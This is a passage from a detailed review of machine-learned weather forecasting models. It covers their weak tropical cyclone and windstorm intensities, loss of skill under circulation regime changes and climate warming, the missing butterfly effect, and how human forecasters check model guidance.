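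The most direct evidence of extrapolation comes from outside weather forecasting. The StormGen study removed 96 storm episodes from the network's training data, all beyond a boundary that combined duration and peak intensity. Hurricane Harvey, which flooded Houston in 2017, was among them. The study reports that many of the storms the network then generated lay beyond the boundary. This suggests that a generative network can exceed its training data, at least in how it combines duration and intensity. But StormGen receives a storm's initial rainfall and an instruction to produce an extreme storm, whereas a weather model must predict an extreme storm from the state of the atmosphere.

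## Whether learned models forecast the strength of storms

A cyclone forecast gives the storm's path, or track, and its intensity, which meteorologists measure by the strongest sustained wind or the lowest central pressure. A model can forecast the track well and the intensity badly, because broad currents of air steer the storm while its strongest winds depend on processes in a small area near the core.

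*Evaluation of Tropical Cyclone Track and Intensity Forecasts* (2024), by Mark DeMaria and colleagues, tested four early learned models (GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and two versions of FourCastNet) on the northern hemisphere's cyclones from May to November 2023. Most of their track errors were no larger than those of ECMWF's model and the American physics-based model, GFS. Their intensity errors were much larger than those of the operational models at every lead time from 12 hours to a week.

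Hurricane Helene, a more recent example, came ashore in Florida in September 2024 with sustained winds of about 120 knots (62 m/s). Messori and colleagues cite a study by Sudler and colleagues in which three learned models forecast Helene's track as well as GFS did but, unlike GFS, underestimated its strength in both wind and central pressure. Warnings based on such a forecast can reach the right stretch of coast but prepare people there for a weaker storm.

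Even a modest error in strength matters when a warning depends on a threshold. A tropical cyclone counts as a hurricane once its sustained winds reach 64 knots (33 m/s). In an invented example, an ensemble's peak winds are normally distributed with a mean of 60 knots and a standard deviation of 8 knots, so the chance of a hurricane appears to be 31%. If every member is 15% too weak, the correct figure is 76%.

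### Three causes of weak storms

Learned models forecast storms too weak partly because training on squared error smooths the forecast, which blurs a storm and weakens its winds. Hurricane Florence in 2018 is a fairly clear example. In *Robustness Test for AI Forecasting of Hurricane Florence Using FourCastNetv2*, Lizerbram, Stevenson and colleagues (2025) ran FourCastNetv2 for three and a half days from ERA5 and compared the results with ERA5. The track was good, but the storm was too weak and faded too soon. Adding random noise to the starting state changed the track little until the noise passed about 10% of each variable's standard deviation, and the storm was too weak at every noise level. Smoothing is the probable cause, because ERA5 was both the training data and the standard of comparison, on the same grid, which rules out weak storms in the archive and a coarse grid.

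A test reported in ECMWF's *Evaluating training strategies in tropical cyclone forecasts* supports the same conclusion. A final round of training on forecasts several steps long greatly improved a learned model's cyclone tracks but made its intensity forecasts much worse. A storm's position is less certain further ahead, so training on longer forecasts tends to make the model blur the storm more.

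The grid is another cause, because each value in ERA5 represents a cell about 28 km wide and a cyclone's strongest winds may cover only part of a cell. If the wind is 70 m/s over a third of a cell and 40 m/s over the rest, the average is 50 m/s. A model could forecast that average perfectly and still be 20 m/s below the peak. *AI-driven weather forecasts enable anticipated attribution of extreme events* (2024) attributes the error in its forecasts of Florence's central pressure, which was about 10–20 hPa too high at almost every lead time, to coarse resolution.

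The training data are also part of the problem, because ERA5's cyclones are too weak. Gomez, Poulain--Auzeau and colleagues (2025), in *Global Forecasting of Tropical Cyclone Intensity Using Neural Weather Models*, cite evidence that reanalyses underestimate the strongest winds by more than a coarse grid would explain. A reanalysis also depends on the available observations and on the approximate formulas in its physics-based model. ERA5's central pressures are somewhat more realistic than its winds.

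The right remedy depends on why the forecast storms are too weak. Probabilistic training can reduce smoothing, but a model that reproduces ERA5's full range of outcomes will also reproduce its underestimates of storm strength.

### Learned ensembles on 178 cyclones

Chalumeau and colleagues tested learned ensembles on tropical cyclones whose winds reached at least 64 knots. For 125 storms in 2021–2023, they used versions of GenCast and Nvidia's FourCastNet 3 trained only on ERA5. For 53 storms in 2025, they used WeatherNext 2 and the operational GenCast, both given a final round of training on ECMWF's HRES-fc0 analyses. They compared both sets of forecasts with the IFS ensemble. Each forecast had 49 or 50 members, started about 12 hours before the first recorded wind and ran for 15 days.

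Averaging the members' positions can hide disagreement between them. If half the members forecast that a typhoon will go north and half that it will go west, the mean track runs between the two, where no member forecasts the storm. The team instead spread a small bell-shaped curve around each member's position, added the curves into a map of probability density and read off the density at the storm's actual position. The score is the negative logarithm of that density, so lower is better.

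| Model and years | Share of storms on which it beat the IFS ensemble | Members that produced the storm |
|---|---|---|
| GenCast, 2021–2023 | 68% | 75% |
| FourCastNet 3, 2021–2023 | 58% | 74% |
| IFS ensemble, 2021–2023 | – | 72% |
| WeatherNext 2, 2025 | about 90% | 79% |
| GenCast (operational), 2025 | 78% | 78% |
| IFS ensemble, 2025 | – | 66% |

WeatherNext 2's average score in 2025 was 12.13, compared with 13.06 for the IFS ensemble. The score is logarithmic, so this difference means that WeatherNext 2 typically assigned about two and a half times as much probability density to the storm's true position as the IFS ensemble did.

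The location scores cover only 41 of the 53 storms in 2025 and 106 of the 125 in the earlier years, because the team required at least ten members of every model to contain the storm. The team also tested only storms that had happened, so the results can't show how often a model forecasts a cyclone that never forms. Chalumeau and colleagues acknowledge that the American physics-based ensemble had better track scores than the learned ensembles in another benchmark, TCBench.

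The learned models' advantage in 2025 extended beyond the storm's centre. Both improved on the IFS ensemble's CRPS by more around cyclones than over the whole globe. They were also better at placing the strongest winds and lowest pressures. The wind comparison used the top 10% of each model's own values, so a model whose winds were uniformly too weak scored no worse. Someone deciding which districts to warn could use a map of these areas, but it doesn't show whether the wind there will exceed 64 knots.

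WeatherNext 2 and GenCast still forecast peak winds that were too low. Their shortfalls against HRES-fc0 were similar at short and medium range, although WeatherNext 2 had the better CRPS and located storms more accurately. The IFS ensemble's average error in peak wind stayed within 10%, or about 2 m/s. Among the learned models' members in 2025, the correlation between errors in position and errors in wind was only about 0.4, so a member that placed a storm well could still get its strength wrong.

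The test helps narrow down the cause. The researchers took each member's strongest wind before averaging across members, so the averaging did not blur the storms. Both learned models also had about as much fine detail as HRES-fc0, or more, in their global wind and pressure maps. General smoothing is therefore unlikely to be the cause, although cyclones cover so little of the globe that this check could miss local smoothing. The quarter-degree grid can't fully explain the difference, because HRES-fc0 and the IFS ensemble had stronger winds on the same grid, although they come from a model that computes on a finer one.

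The remaining possible cause of the weak storms is ERA5. The range of winds and pressures in the learned models' storms was closer to ERA5's than to HRES-fc0's, even after the final training on HRES-fc0. A model seems to keep the weak storms of ERA5, on which it trained first and longest. Chalumeau and colleagues say that the resemblance doesn't prove this. Training one model on HRES-fc0 alone and another on both datasets would be a more direct test.

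### What counts as the true wind

A forecast's winds can agree with ERA5 and still be unrealistic. In the 2021–2023 test, the IFS ensemble's winds were often stronger than ERA5's. This counts as an error when ERA5 is the reference, but the ensemble may have been closer to the real storm. FourCastNet 3 had a smaller wind error than GenCast for about the first six days, but that error was also measured against ERA5, so its winds were not necessarily more realistic.

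HRES-fc0 has stronger cyclones than ERA5, but it is still a model's estimate. A more independent reference is IBTrACS, a global archive of the positions, winds and pressures that weather agencies record for each tropical cyclone. Messori and colleagues point out that the ranking of models on cyclone intensity can reverse when these records replace ERA5 as the reference. Zhong and colleagues, for example, found that FuXi forecast intensity less accurately than HRES when both were compared with observed records.

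IBTrACS has its own uncertainties. Its winds are one-minute averages at the strongest point of a storm, rounded to 5 knots, whereas ERA5 gives instantaneous averages over grid cells. Its older records are less certain, especially those from before reliable satellite images. But IBTrACS is closer than a reanalysis to the wind that reaches people, which is what emergency managers prepare for.

A warning also depends on the ensemble's spread. Even in a reliable ensemble of 49 members, the true value is higher than every member about once in 50 cases. In 2025 the winds in HRES-fc0 fell outside the range of the learned ensembles too often, and more often above it than below. A forecaster should therefore not treat the chance of a hurricane as zero when no member reaches 64 knots. The IFS ensemble, by contrast, had too much spread at short and medium range.

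The weak storms kept a realistic relation between wind and pressure, which statistical correction can use. The rank correlation between the two was −0.83 for WeatherNext 2 and −0.84 for GenCast, compared with −0.88 for HRES-fc0. Training scores WeatherNext 2 on each variable separately at each place, so the model had to learn this relation indirectly.

### Training on observed storms

Google DeepMind included the observed records in the training data for one of its models. *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI* (Alet, Andersson and colleagues, 2026) describes this model, WeatherNext Cyclones, which has the same basic design as WeatherNext 2. The company trained it on nearly 5,000 past storms in IBTrACS as well as on ERA5 and HRES-fc0, according to ETV Bharat's *How Google DeepMind's Open-Source WeatherNext AI Gives Forecasters An Extra Day* (2026).

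The researchers turned the storm records into maps that a network can learn to predict. One map gives the probability that a cyclone exists at each point, with a smooth blob around each recorded centre. Others give the storm's properties, such as its strongest wind, lowest pressure and how far winds of 34, 50 and 64 knots extend from the centre. The network trained on ERA5 alone for two long stages, then also learned to predict the storm maps in later stages. When it makes a forecast, it produces the storm maps alongside the ordinary weather forecast, and a separate program reads each storm's track and strength from those maps.

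Training on IBTrACS improved the intensity forecasts, but it did not make storms stronger on the weather maps. The training made a negligible difference when Alet and colleagues estimated intensity from the model's ordinary pressure maps, but the improvement appeared when they read the wind from the storm maps. In effect, the network learned to predict the observed strength of a storm that still looked too weak on its weather map. A referee noted in the peer review file of *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI* that the storm properties don't feed back into the weather forecast. Anyone who applies a warning threshold to the model's ordinary wind map will still miss strong storms.

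A model can forecast intensity well on a coarse grid, as WeatherNext Cyclones does at 28 km. For storms in the North Atlantic and eastern Pacific in 2023 and 2024, its intensity errors were lower than those of HAFS, the specialised American hurricane model, at almost all lead times. The team acknowledges that the comparison somewhat favours WeatherNext Cyclones, because it compares an ensemble average with single forecasts. Google DeepMind (2026) claims that the model's three-day forecasts are about as good as earlier models' two-day forecasts.

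Two outside evaluations offer some support. One of the paper's referees had separately evaluated the live forecasts and found that they gave better probabilities for intensity and rapid strengthening than existing models did. *Google's AI weather model is outperforming US supercomputer forecasts this hurricane season* (Jacobs, 2025) reports a preliminary comparison of 13 Atlantic storms in 2025 by Brian McNoldy of the University of Miami, in which the DeepMind ensemble's average performed best on both track and intensity.

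The bias has shrunk but not disappeared. *FAST-ML* (2026) compares its own system with FNV3, the DeepMind cyclone model on the company's Weather Lab site. For a storm with an observed peak of 120 knots, FNV3's ensemble average peaked at 114 knots. Both systems underestimated the peak of another storm, which reached 145 knots (Category 5). These are single storms chosen by a competitor, and an ensemble average will usually miss a sharp peak because its members peak at different times. For judging whether a storm will exceed a given wind speed, the share of members above that speed is more useful than the average.

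Training on the observed records in IBTrACS lets the network learn from real Category 5 winds that ERA5 shows as much weaker, but a storm stronger than any in those records would still be outside the range of its training data. The records are also uneven in quality. WeatherNext Cyclones learned from American agencies' wind estimates for every ocean, and a referee asked whether it might wrongly apply lessons from the well-observed North Atlantic to the Indian Ocean.

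Learned models may not need full retraining to forecast intensity better. Gomez and colleagues trained small statistical models to estimate observed intensity from the forecasts of Pangu-Weather and the second version of FourCastNet, and obtained reliable probabilities up to five days ahead. Even linear equations extracted information from the forecasts that was not in the starting state alone. *AIFS-TC* (2026) describes a simple correction that makes ECMWF's learned model competitive with the leading operational intensity forecasts. Alet and colleagues reduced GenCast's errors by estimating each storm's wind from its central pressure instead of reading it from the wind map.

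### Windstorms in Europe

European windstorms are extratropical cyclones, whereas IBTrACS is an archive of tropical cyclones. A referee asked the DeepMind team whether their method would extend to extratropical storms, because renaming the model had not settled this question.

Storm Ciarán struck north-western Europe in November 2023, with gusts of more than 200 km/h in Brittany. Lizerbram and colleagues cite a study by Charlton-Perez and colleagues that compared GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and two versions of FourCastNet with the IFS. The learned models often predicted the storm's path as well as the IFS or better, but they consistently underestimated its winds. None of the four models predicts gusts, so a warning based on a gust threshold requires converting their wind forecasts, which are already too low, into gusts.

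The result was similar for Storm Poly in July 2023. Messori and colleagues cite a study of Bris, a learned model with a finer grid over a chosen region. Bris missed the strongest winds near the storm's centre and broke some of the physical balances between wind and pressure. A regional physics-based model did better. Weather stations could supply the missing observations for a correction, as they already do for ordinary wind forecasts, but any one station rarely records very strong winds.

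The best forecast for a user also depends on the cost of a false alarm. Messori and colleagues describe a study by Olivetti and colleagues that estimated the economic value of AIFS and HRES forecasts of extreme temperature and wind. HRES predicted more of the extremes and was more valuable where protection is cheap compared with the damage it prevents. AIFS gave fewer false alarms and was more valuable where protection is expensive. A harbour that only has to double its mooring lines might therefore prefer HRES, while a factory that loses a day's production whenever it shuts down might prefer AIFS. The better choice also varied with the place and the type of weather.

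## Whether skill survives a change of regime

A change of regime can last for a season or permanently, much longer than a record-breaking day or a violent storm, and it affects forecasts of ordinary weather too. The circulation may switch to another pattern, the climate may warm, or the observations and analyses used to set a forecast's starting state may change. Any of these can give a learned model unfamiliar inputs, or cause familiar inputs to be followed by different weather because they leave out something relevant.

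To see how the missing information matters, write the true change in the weather over one step as F(x, z), where x is what the network receives and z is everything else that matters, such as sea temperature or soil moisture. Training on squared error then pushes the network towards

f(x) = E[F(x, z) | x]

which is the average over the values of z that went with x in the archive. If those values become more or less common, the average is wrong, although F has not changed. In an invented example, a certain summer pattern leads to a warming of 1 K over moist soil and 3 K over dry soil, and the soil was dry in a quarter of the archive's cases. The network learns to forecast 1.5 K. If the climate dries until the soil is dry in three-quarters of cases, the average warming is 2.5 K. The forecasts are then 1 K too low on average, without a single new value in the inputs. A physics-based model avoids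 this error only if it represents the soil and starts with roughly the right moisture.

### Switches of circulation

Weather outside the tropics moves between several large-scale patterns. In blocking, a nearly stationary area of high pressure diverts the usual westerly winds for a week or more. The North Atlantic Oscillation (NAO) is a fluctuation in the difference in air pressure between Iceland and the Azores, and its negative phase tends to bring cold winters to northern Europe. During El Niño, the tropical Pacific is unusually warm, which shifts winds and rainfall over much of the world.

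These patterns have all come and gone many times since 1979, so the ERA5 data used to train a model usually include similar switches between them. A forecast for the next few days also starts from atmospheric conditions that may already show signs of the switch. Models are more likely to lose skill weeks or months ahead, when the sea and land have had time to influence the circulation, and in years when a pattern is unusually strong.

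Chris Kent and colleagues at the Met Office tested ACE2, a learned model from the Allen Institute for AI, at this range by forecasting the 23 northern winters from 1993/94 to 2015/16. According to the Met Office's *Machine learning model demonstrates promising seasonal forecasting capability*, the correlation between ACE2's forecasts of the winter North Atlantic Oscillation and the outcomes was just under 0.5, where 1 would be perfect. Physics-based models typically score between 0.3 and 0.6. With only 23 winters, a correlation of 0.5 has a 95% confidence range of roughly 0.1 to 0.75, so these figures can't show which kind of model is better.

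ACE2 poorly predicted the winter of 2009/10, which had the most negative NAO on record and was the eighth coldest in the UK since 1884. Adam Scaife, a co-author, said the model performed poorly in conditions beyond its training data because it lacked the physics of conventional models. *Seasonal forecasts of northern hemisphere winter 2009/10* reports that GloSea4, the Met Office's physics-based system of the time, predicted a negative NAO in each of its forecasts from September, October and November 2009.

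One winter is weak evidence for a ceiling, partly because seasonal forecasts are usually averages of many ensemble members. A correlation of 0.5 means that only about a quarter of the winter-to-winter variation is predictable. By the same reasoning as for record temperatures, even a well-calibrated ensemble mean would show, on average, only a quarter of a record anomaly. A forecast that was too mild would therefore be unsurprising from either kind of model. GloSea4 did predict the right sign, which is a fairer test.

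*CNN-based forecasting of early winter NAO using sea surface temperature* (2026) describes a smaller network that predicts the NAO for November and December from sea surface temperatures alone. It had some skill over 1950–2023 but failed in strong El Niño events such as that of 1997/98, probably because its training data contained so few of them. A simple linear model failed in those events too. A linear model can extrapolate to a stronger El Niño than any in its training data, so it should have worked if strong events only had larger versions of the usual effects. Its failure suggests that the relation between sea surface temperature and the NAO is different in those years, although the NAO varies so much by chance that there are too few events to be sure.

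The network also predicted large NAO values less well than the linear model did, possibly because its layers set negative numbers to zero and keep only local maxima.

The link between sea temperatures and the NAO may also change permanently. Seasonal forecasts rely partly on persistent patterns of sea temperature in the North Atlantic, and Colfescu (2026) notes that it is unclear whether their effect on the NAO will stay the same as the climate warms. The skill of physics-based forecasts has also varied between decades. *Atmospheric seasonal forecasts of the twentieth century* used ECMWF's atmospheric model to forecast every winter from 1900 to 2010 with 51 ensemble members. Its skill at predicting the NAO was fairly low in the 1950s and 1960s but higher before that, so poor early observations probably don't explain the low skill. Some periods seem harder for any model to predict. A fall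 in a learned model's skill therefore points to a fault in what it has learned only if a physics-based model does better in the same years.

In a study of the western United States by He and colleagues (2022), cited by Messori and colleagues, learned models beat SubX, a group of physics-based models, on average at ranges beyond two weeks. But most of the learned models' worst forecasts came during cold waves, which the physics-based models predicted reasonably well. The learned models were early ones, and smoothing could explain part of the failure. Still, the result resembles a later one for FuXi-S2S, which forecast Eurasian cold spells less well when the circulation type was unusual.

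Learned models do better with El Niño when they receive sea temperatures and are tested on its typical effects. *AIMIP Phase 1* (Henn, Bretherton and colleagues, 2026) compared eight models from six groups that simulate the atmosphere over several decades. Most are purely learned, though Google's two NeuralGCM versions combine a neural network with equations of motion. The models received the observed monthly sea temperatures and sea ice. They reproduced the temperature changes that accompany El Niño in ERA5 with small errors over the tropical oceans, and most had slightly smaller errors than CM4, a physics-based model from NOAA. The measure averages strong and weak events, so it doesn't show how the models would handle another El Niño as strong as that of 1997/98.

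### A warmer climate

Warming takes temperatures beyond the training range in some places and changes the sea ice, soil and greenhouse gases that most learned weather models do not take as input. Rackow, Koldunov and colleagues (2024), in *Robustness of AI-based weather forecasts in a changing climate*, tested how much this affects ten-day forecasts. They used early versions of three models (AIFS, GraphCast and Pangu-Weather) without retraining them, and started a forecast on every day of three years.

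The year 1955 represented a pre-industrial climate and 2023 represented the present. The 1955 data came from the part of ERA5 that covers years before 1979, and that year was about 1.4 K colder than 2023. The third year, 2049, came from a detailed simulation by a version of ECMWF's physics-based model coupled to an ocean model. That year was about 2.9 K warmer than before industrialisation and 1.5 K warmer than 2023.

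The forecasts had skill in all three climates. The RMSE for near-surface temperature was similar in 2049 and 2023. Rackow and colleagues conclude that the processes behind day-to-day weather, such as the large waves in the westerly winds, probably don't change much in a warmer climate, at least globally.

But the global average temperature in the forecasts drifted. The table gives the approximate drift over ten days.

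| Model | 1955 | 2023 | 2049 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIFS | +0.3 K | Close to zero | −0.4 K |
| GraphCast | +0.3 K | Close to zero | Close to zero |
| Pangu-Weather | −0.3 K | −0.3 K | −0.7 K |

AIFS warmed the cold year and cooled the warm one, moving towards the climate of its training data in each case. Pangu-Weather cools by about 0.3 K in any year, so the warmer climate accounts for the remaining 0.4 K of its cooling in the warm year, the same as for AIFS. Both models therefore lost about a quarter of the 1.5 K difference between 2023 and 2049 in ten days. GraphCast cooled the land and warmed the tropical oceans by amounts that cancelled out, so it seems unaffected on average.

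Such a drift barely changes the usual score, the root-mean-square error (RMSE). If the random error after ten days were 3 K, a bias of 0.4 K would raise the RMSE only to √(3² + 0.4²), or 3.03 K. The bias matters much more to someone counting how often the temperature passes a threshold.

The location of the drift suggests a cause. Over land, the forecasts cooled most where the simulated climate warmed most between 2023 and 2049. All three models' forecasts also cooled strongly over the Weddell Sea, off Antarctica, where the simulation had lost much of its sea ice. None of the models receives sea ice as an input, so they forecast the air temperatures that went with the earlier, larger ice cover. Rackow and colleagues think soil moisture may matter in a similar way over land, because it affects how hot a heatwave becomes and is hard to infer from atmospheric data. In both cases the relation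 between the inputs and the outcome has changed, as in the example of the drying soil.

The 2049 result depends on a simulation. AIFS and GraphCast had a final round of training on data from ECMWF's model, which may have helped them imitate a future computed by a version of the same model. But the drift is unlikely to come from comparing three different kinds of data. When the team used the simulation alone for years such as 2020, 2025 and 2049, a strong cold bias again appeared only in 2049.

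*AIMIP Phase 1* is a harder test, because its models run for decades without being restarted from a fresh analysis each day. Henn and colleagues required the groups to train on ERA5 for 1979–2014, then ran the models to the end of 2024. Most of the models were too cold in the last ten years. NeuralGCM, ArchesWeather and DLESyM reproduced that decade's faster warming fairly well, but three others, including a version of ACE2, warmed too little. DLESyM had a small advantage, since its training data ran to mid-2016. The runs of CM4, a physics-based model, end in 2014, so the comparison doesn't show whether such a model would have done better.

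The models were given the sea temperatures in these runs, and air just above the sea stays close to the temperature of the water. *A Comparison of Uncertainty in AI and Dynamical Climate Ensembles* (2026) therefore leaves the oceans out of its analysis of air temperature. The real test is over land, where many of the models underestimated the extra warming even in the years they had trained on.

None of the models received the concentration of carbon dioxide as an input. Because it rises every year, a network can use it to identify the year and memorise when each large El Niño happened instead of learning what El Niño does. Without it, a model can learn the effects of greenhouse gases only through the sea temperatures that rose with them, which works as long as the two keep rising together. Beucler and colleagues argue that a learned climate model should receive greenhouse gases and other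 outside influences as explicit inputs that a researcher can vary independently.

Henn and colleagues also asked for runs with every sea temperature raised by 2 K and by 4 K, which puts the inputs far outside the training data. The models' responses diverged. Gavin (2026) calls them "very diverse and mostly unreliable" in *AI and climate modeling update*, a post on the climate scientists' blog RealClimate. Gavin suggests that networks learn to rely on persistence, because tomorrow's weather usually resembles today's, and so keep the air close to its previous state when the sea suddenly becomes warmer. A physics-based model would warm the air.

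Nobody knows the true answer for such a world, and physics-based models give only a plausible range. Henn and colleagues expected large errors from models trained only on ERA5, and caution that the result may be little help in judging how useful the models are in a climate close to today's. The ten-day drift is more relevant to weather forecasts, which start from a new analysis every few hours.

### How trained models age

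A model's training data stop at some date while the climate keeps changing, so its forecasts might get worse with every year of use. In *AIMIP Phase 1*, the models generally had larger biases in 2015–2024 than in the training years. Part of this increase would occur even in a stable climate, because networks fit their training data better than new data.

Lam and colleagues had tested this more directly by training four versions of GraphCast on data ending in 2017, 2018, 2019 and 2020, and using each to forecast the weather of 2021. More recent training data gave better forecasts, though even the oldest version remained competitive with HRES. The newer versions also had up to three more years of examples, so the improvement may not be due to recency alone.

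Global warming alone probably makes a weather model's forecasts worse only slowly. In a climate 1.5 K warmer than 2023, AIFS forecasts cooled by about 0.4 K over ten days. If this drift grows in proportion to the warming, and the world warms by about 0.25 K per decade, a decade of warming would add less than 0.1 K of drift to a ten-day forecast. This is a rough estimate, but Rackow and colleagues also found no clear global bias in AIFS and GraphCast in 2023, two to three years after their training data ended.

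Models lose skill with age faster than the global figure shows in places where the surface is changing quickly. In 2023, when sea ice around Antarctica fell to a record low, the AIFS forecasts were too cold in the polar regions where ice was missing. The year was only slightly warmer than the last training years, but where the ice was missing, the same weather pattern now came with warmer air.

### Changes in observations and analyses

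A learned model can also suddenly lose skill, even if the weather hasn't changed, when the analysis its forecasts start from changes, as ECMWF's did with the upgrade of May 2026. Such an upgrade alters both the model's inputs and the later analyses used to verify its forecasts.

Learned models are tied to their data because of how a reanalysis is made. ERA5 is built from short physics-based forecasts that are each corrected by observations, and the corrections are called analysis increments. A network trained on ERA5 therefore learns how the physics-based model changes the weather plus the average correction. *ACE* (2023), which introduced the first version of the Allen Institute's climate model, gives the increments' lack of clear physical meaning as one reason for training on a physics-based simulation instead.

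Suppose the physics-based model cools a remote ocean region by 0.2 K too much between analyses, and a satellite's readings always correct the error. The network learns that the temperature there stays the same. If the satellite fails and nothing else corrects the error, the analyses become steadily colder and the network's forecasts no longer match them. The network might be right about how the air changes, but it would start from the wrong temperature, and its forecasts would count as errors when compared with the new analyses.

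Losing a satellite affects most learned models only through the analysis, so it would also degrade a physics-based forecast started from the same analysis. Models that use observations directly, such as ECMWF's experimental AI-DOP, are probably more vulnerable, because they would lose one of their inputs.

The 1955 forecasts suggest how sparser observations affect learned models. ERA5 had about 5,000 observations over land per day for that year, compared with 10,000–20,000 for 1979–2020. All three learned models had larger errors in 1955 than in 2023, though they still had skill. The colder climate was probably not the main reason. The simulated climate of 2049 was further from the training years than the climate of 1955, yet errors in 2049 were no larger than in 2023. The 2049 forecasts started from a state that the team knew exactly, whereas both the starting states and the reference for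 1955 were uncertain. The comparison is indirect, and it concerns fewer observations everywhere, not the loss of a single important instrument.

Models also tend to score best against the data they trained on, which either makes a change of data look more harmful to users than it is or hides existing errors. Gupta, Sheshadri and Suri (2025), in *MAUSAM*, compared seven learned models with several datasets over India in 2022. Six generally had their lowest errors against ERA5, while Aurora, which trained on sixteen datasets, came closest to HRES. GraphCast was closest to ERA5 for the first day but to HRES at longer range, most likely because its final training used ECMWF's operational data.

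The models' errors were 15–45% larger against 458 Indian weather stations than against ERA5. Some of this gap would exist for any model, because a thermometer measures one spot and a forecast describes the average over a grid cell. But the gap also means that a model can keep matching its reference data while its forecasts differ from the weather people experience, and that changing the reference can change the model's score without changing how much they differ.

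### Whether the models have learned dynamics

If a network has learned how the atmosphere works, rather than what it usually does, its skill should carry over to a new regime. In experiments by Hakim and Masanam, Pangu-Weather responded realistically to artificial disturbances, which suggests that it has learned how large-scale weather works. The skill that Rackow and colleagues found in forecasts for a simulated 2049 climate is further evidence that networks can learn this.

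Results are less favourable in tests of the butterfly effect. In simple chaotic systems, a small error grows at a steady rate. If errors double every two days, reducing the starting error a thousandfold gains about 20 days of useful forecast, and another thousandfold reduction gains 20 more. In the real atmosphere, each further reduction is thought to gain less time than the one before, because errors grow fastest in the smallest features, such as individual clouds, and spread from there to larger ones. Even a nearly perfect starting state would then allow useful forecasts only up to a finite limit.

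Tobias Selz and George Craig found in 2023 that Pangu-Weather, a learned model, does not reproduce the rapid growth of very small errors. They ran forecasts from slightly different starting states, making the initial differences smaller each time. In ICON, a physics-based model, even tiny differences grew by orders of magnitude within a day or two, but in Pangu-Weather they grew slowly, at the same rate whatever their size. A follow-up in 2026 found the same in other models, including GenCast and the hybrid NeuralGCM.

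In *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* (August 2026), Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues reversed the order of the training data so that a network learned to work out yesterday's weather from today's. It had useful skill for 6.5 days into the past, compared with 9.1 days into the future for an identical network trained forwards.

Physics-based models can't do this, because friction and mixing erase information. The spread of heat along a metal bar is the simplest case:

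∂T/∂t = κ ∂²T/∂s²

Here T is the temperature, s the position along the bar and κ a constant. A ripple in temperature with wavenumber k (2π times the number of waves per unit of length) fades as exp(−κk²t). When the equation is run backwards, the ripple grows as exp(κk²t). The shortest ripples grow fastest, so even the slightest error soon swamps the calculation. A network can run the weather backwards, which suggests that it has learned something smoother than the real atmosphere.

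To find out why, Hassanzadeh and colleagues used a small mathematical system called Lorenz 96, in which 8 slow variables stand for large-scale weather and 256 fast ones for small-scale processes. They trained networks of identical design on data with different amounts of detail removed. Networks trained only on the slow variables, at long time steps, behaved like data-driven weather models: they forecast well, ran backwards with some skill and had no butterfly effect. Networks trained on complete data behaved much more like the true system, in that small differences grew rapidly and backward runs became unstable, but their forecasts of the slow variables were about seven times worse.

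A network trained on coarse data lacks the butterfly effect because it learns the average effect of the small scales on the large ones, without the small errors that would spread upwards. ERA5 is coarse in this sense, since it has no individual clouds and modellers usually train on steps of 6 to 24 hours. Beucler and colleagues trace the missing butterfly effect partly to the way analyses are made. But it is also missing from some networks trained on Lorenz 96 and from networks trained on a simple climate model, neither of which involves an analysis, so coarse data alone seem to be enough. The averaging that comes from training on squared error isn't the main cause, because all the Lorenz 96 networks were trained that way and some still showed rapid error growth.

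The evidence from a real weather model is weaker. Pangu-Weather consists of four networks with steps of 24, 6, 3 and 1 hours, which its developers combined so that a forecast needs as few steps as possible. When Hassanzadeh and colleagues ran each network on its own, small differences grew faster with shorter steps, but useful skill fell from 9.3 days with the 24-hour network to 2.0 days with the 1-hour one. The 1-hour network takes 24 times as many steps, and ordinary errors build up with each one, which could account for much of the loss. Hassanzadeh and colleagues don't claim that the rapid growth of differences in the 1-hour network is the real butterfly effect, and they note that this network produced more small-scale variation than ERA5 contains.

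The missing butterfly effect may matter little for everyday forecasts, because learned and physics-based models behaved similarly when the starting states differed by larger amounts. It would matter more to anyone who used a learned model to estimate how far ahead the weather can be predicted at all.

The more serious concern under a change of regime is that a network learns the average effect of the small scales from the climate of its training years. If clouds or storms respond differently in a warmer world, the same large-scale state may develop differently, and the difference would not be visible in the coarse inputs. Physics-based models have a similar weakness in their approximate formulas for clouds, but researchers can examine and change a formula separately. Hassanzadeh and colleagues cite experiments in which leaving out some variables was enough to make idealised learned models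 respond wrongly to an outside influence. They suspect that the loss of small-scale detail matters most in long climate simulations.

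## How forecasters notice that guidance has drifted

A learned model's forecast looks the same whether or not the regime has changed, so forecasters need other evidence that it has drifted from the actual weather. When a single forecast goes wrong within hours, a person may spot it at once. A small bias that persists for months is much harder to see, and statistical monitoring is better at finding it.

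### A routine for checking a forecast

Procedures differ between weather services, but a careful forecaster uses satellite images, radar and station reports to form a picture of the atmosphere before looking at the guidance. According to Ramsdale, forecasters usually assess the broad pattern first, then the local detail.

Looking at the observations before the model's guidance helps because a number seen early pulls later estimates towards it, an effect called anchoring. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, Kahneman and Klein (2009) give an example in which one group is asked whether the average price of German cars is above or below $100,000, and another whether it is above or below $30,000. The groups' own estimates of the average may then differ by $35,000. A forecaster who has already seen 15 inches of snow on a model's chart may read the satellite image with that figure in mind.

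The forecaster then compares the model's starting state, called the analysis, with the observations. If the analysis puts a low 100 km east of where satellite images and buoys show it, the forecast track is probably wrong too. The forecaster can also check the first few hours of the forecast, which have already passed, against observations. A mismatch may also come from a faulty instrument, since the analysis already includes most of the same readings.

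Forecasters also compare successive runs of a model and the forecasts of different models. Each run starts from newer observations, so small changes are normal, but a large jump shows that the outcome depends on details the analysis doesn't determine precisely. Disagreement between models is a similar warning. Blue Hill Observatory in Massachusetts published discussions that made such comparisons before the blizzard of February 2026. In one, the British and European models had the storm missing southern New England completely, unlike the American Global Forecast System (GFS), and the writer suggested that the best forecast was "to not make a forecast at all". In another, the observatory noted that the European model had changed from a complete miss to some impact, while the other models were moving the storm further offshore.

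These comparisons can't show which forecast is right, so the forecaster also asks what mechanism would produce each one. Once the models agreed better, Blue Hill Observatory described such a mechanism. A trough, or southward dip in the high-level winds, would tilt so that its southern end swung ahead, and a low would deepen rapidly beneath it over the sharp temperature contrast beside the Gulf Stream. The forecaster can check each part of that account against observations, and a trough weaker than the one in the model would be a reason to doubt the storm. After these checks, the forecaster keeps the original picture, adjusts it or discards it.

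### Revising the picture

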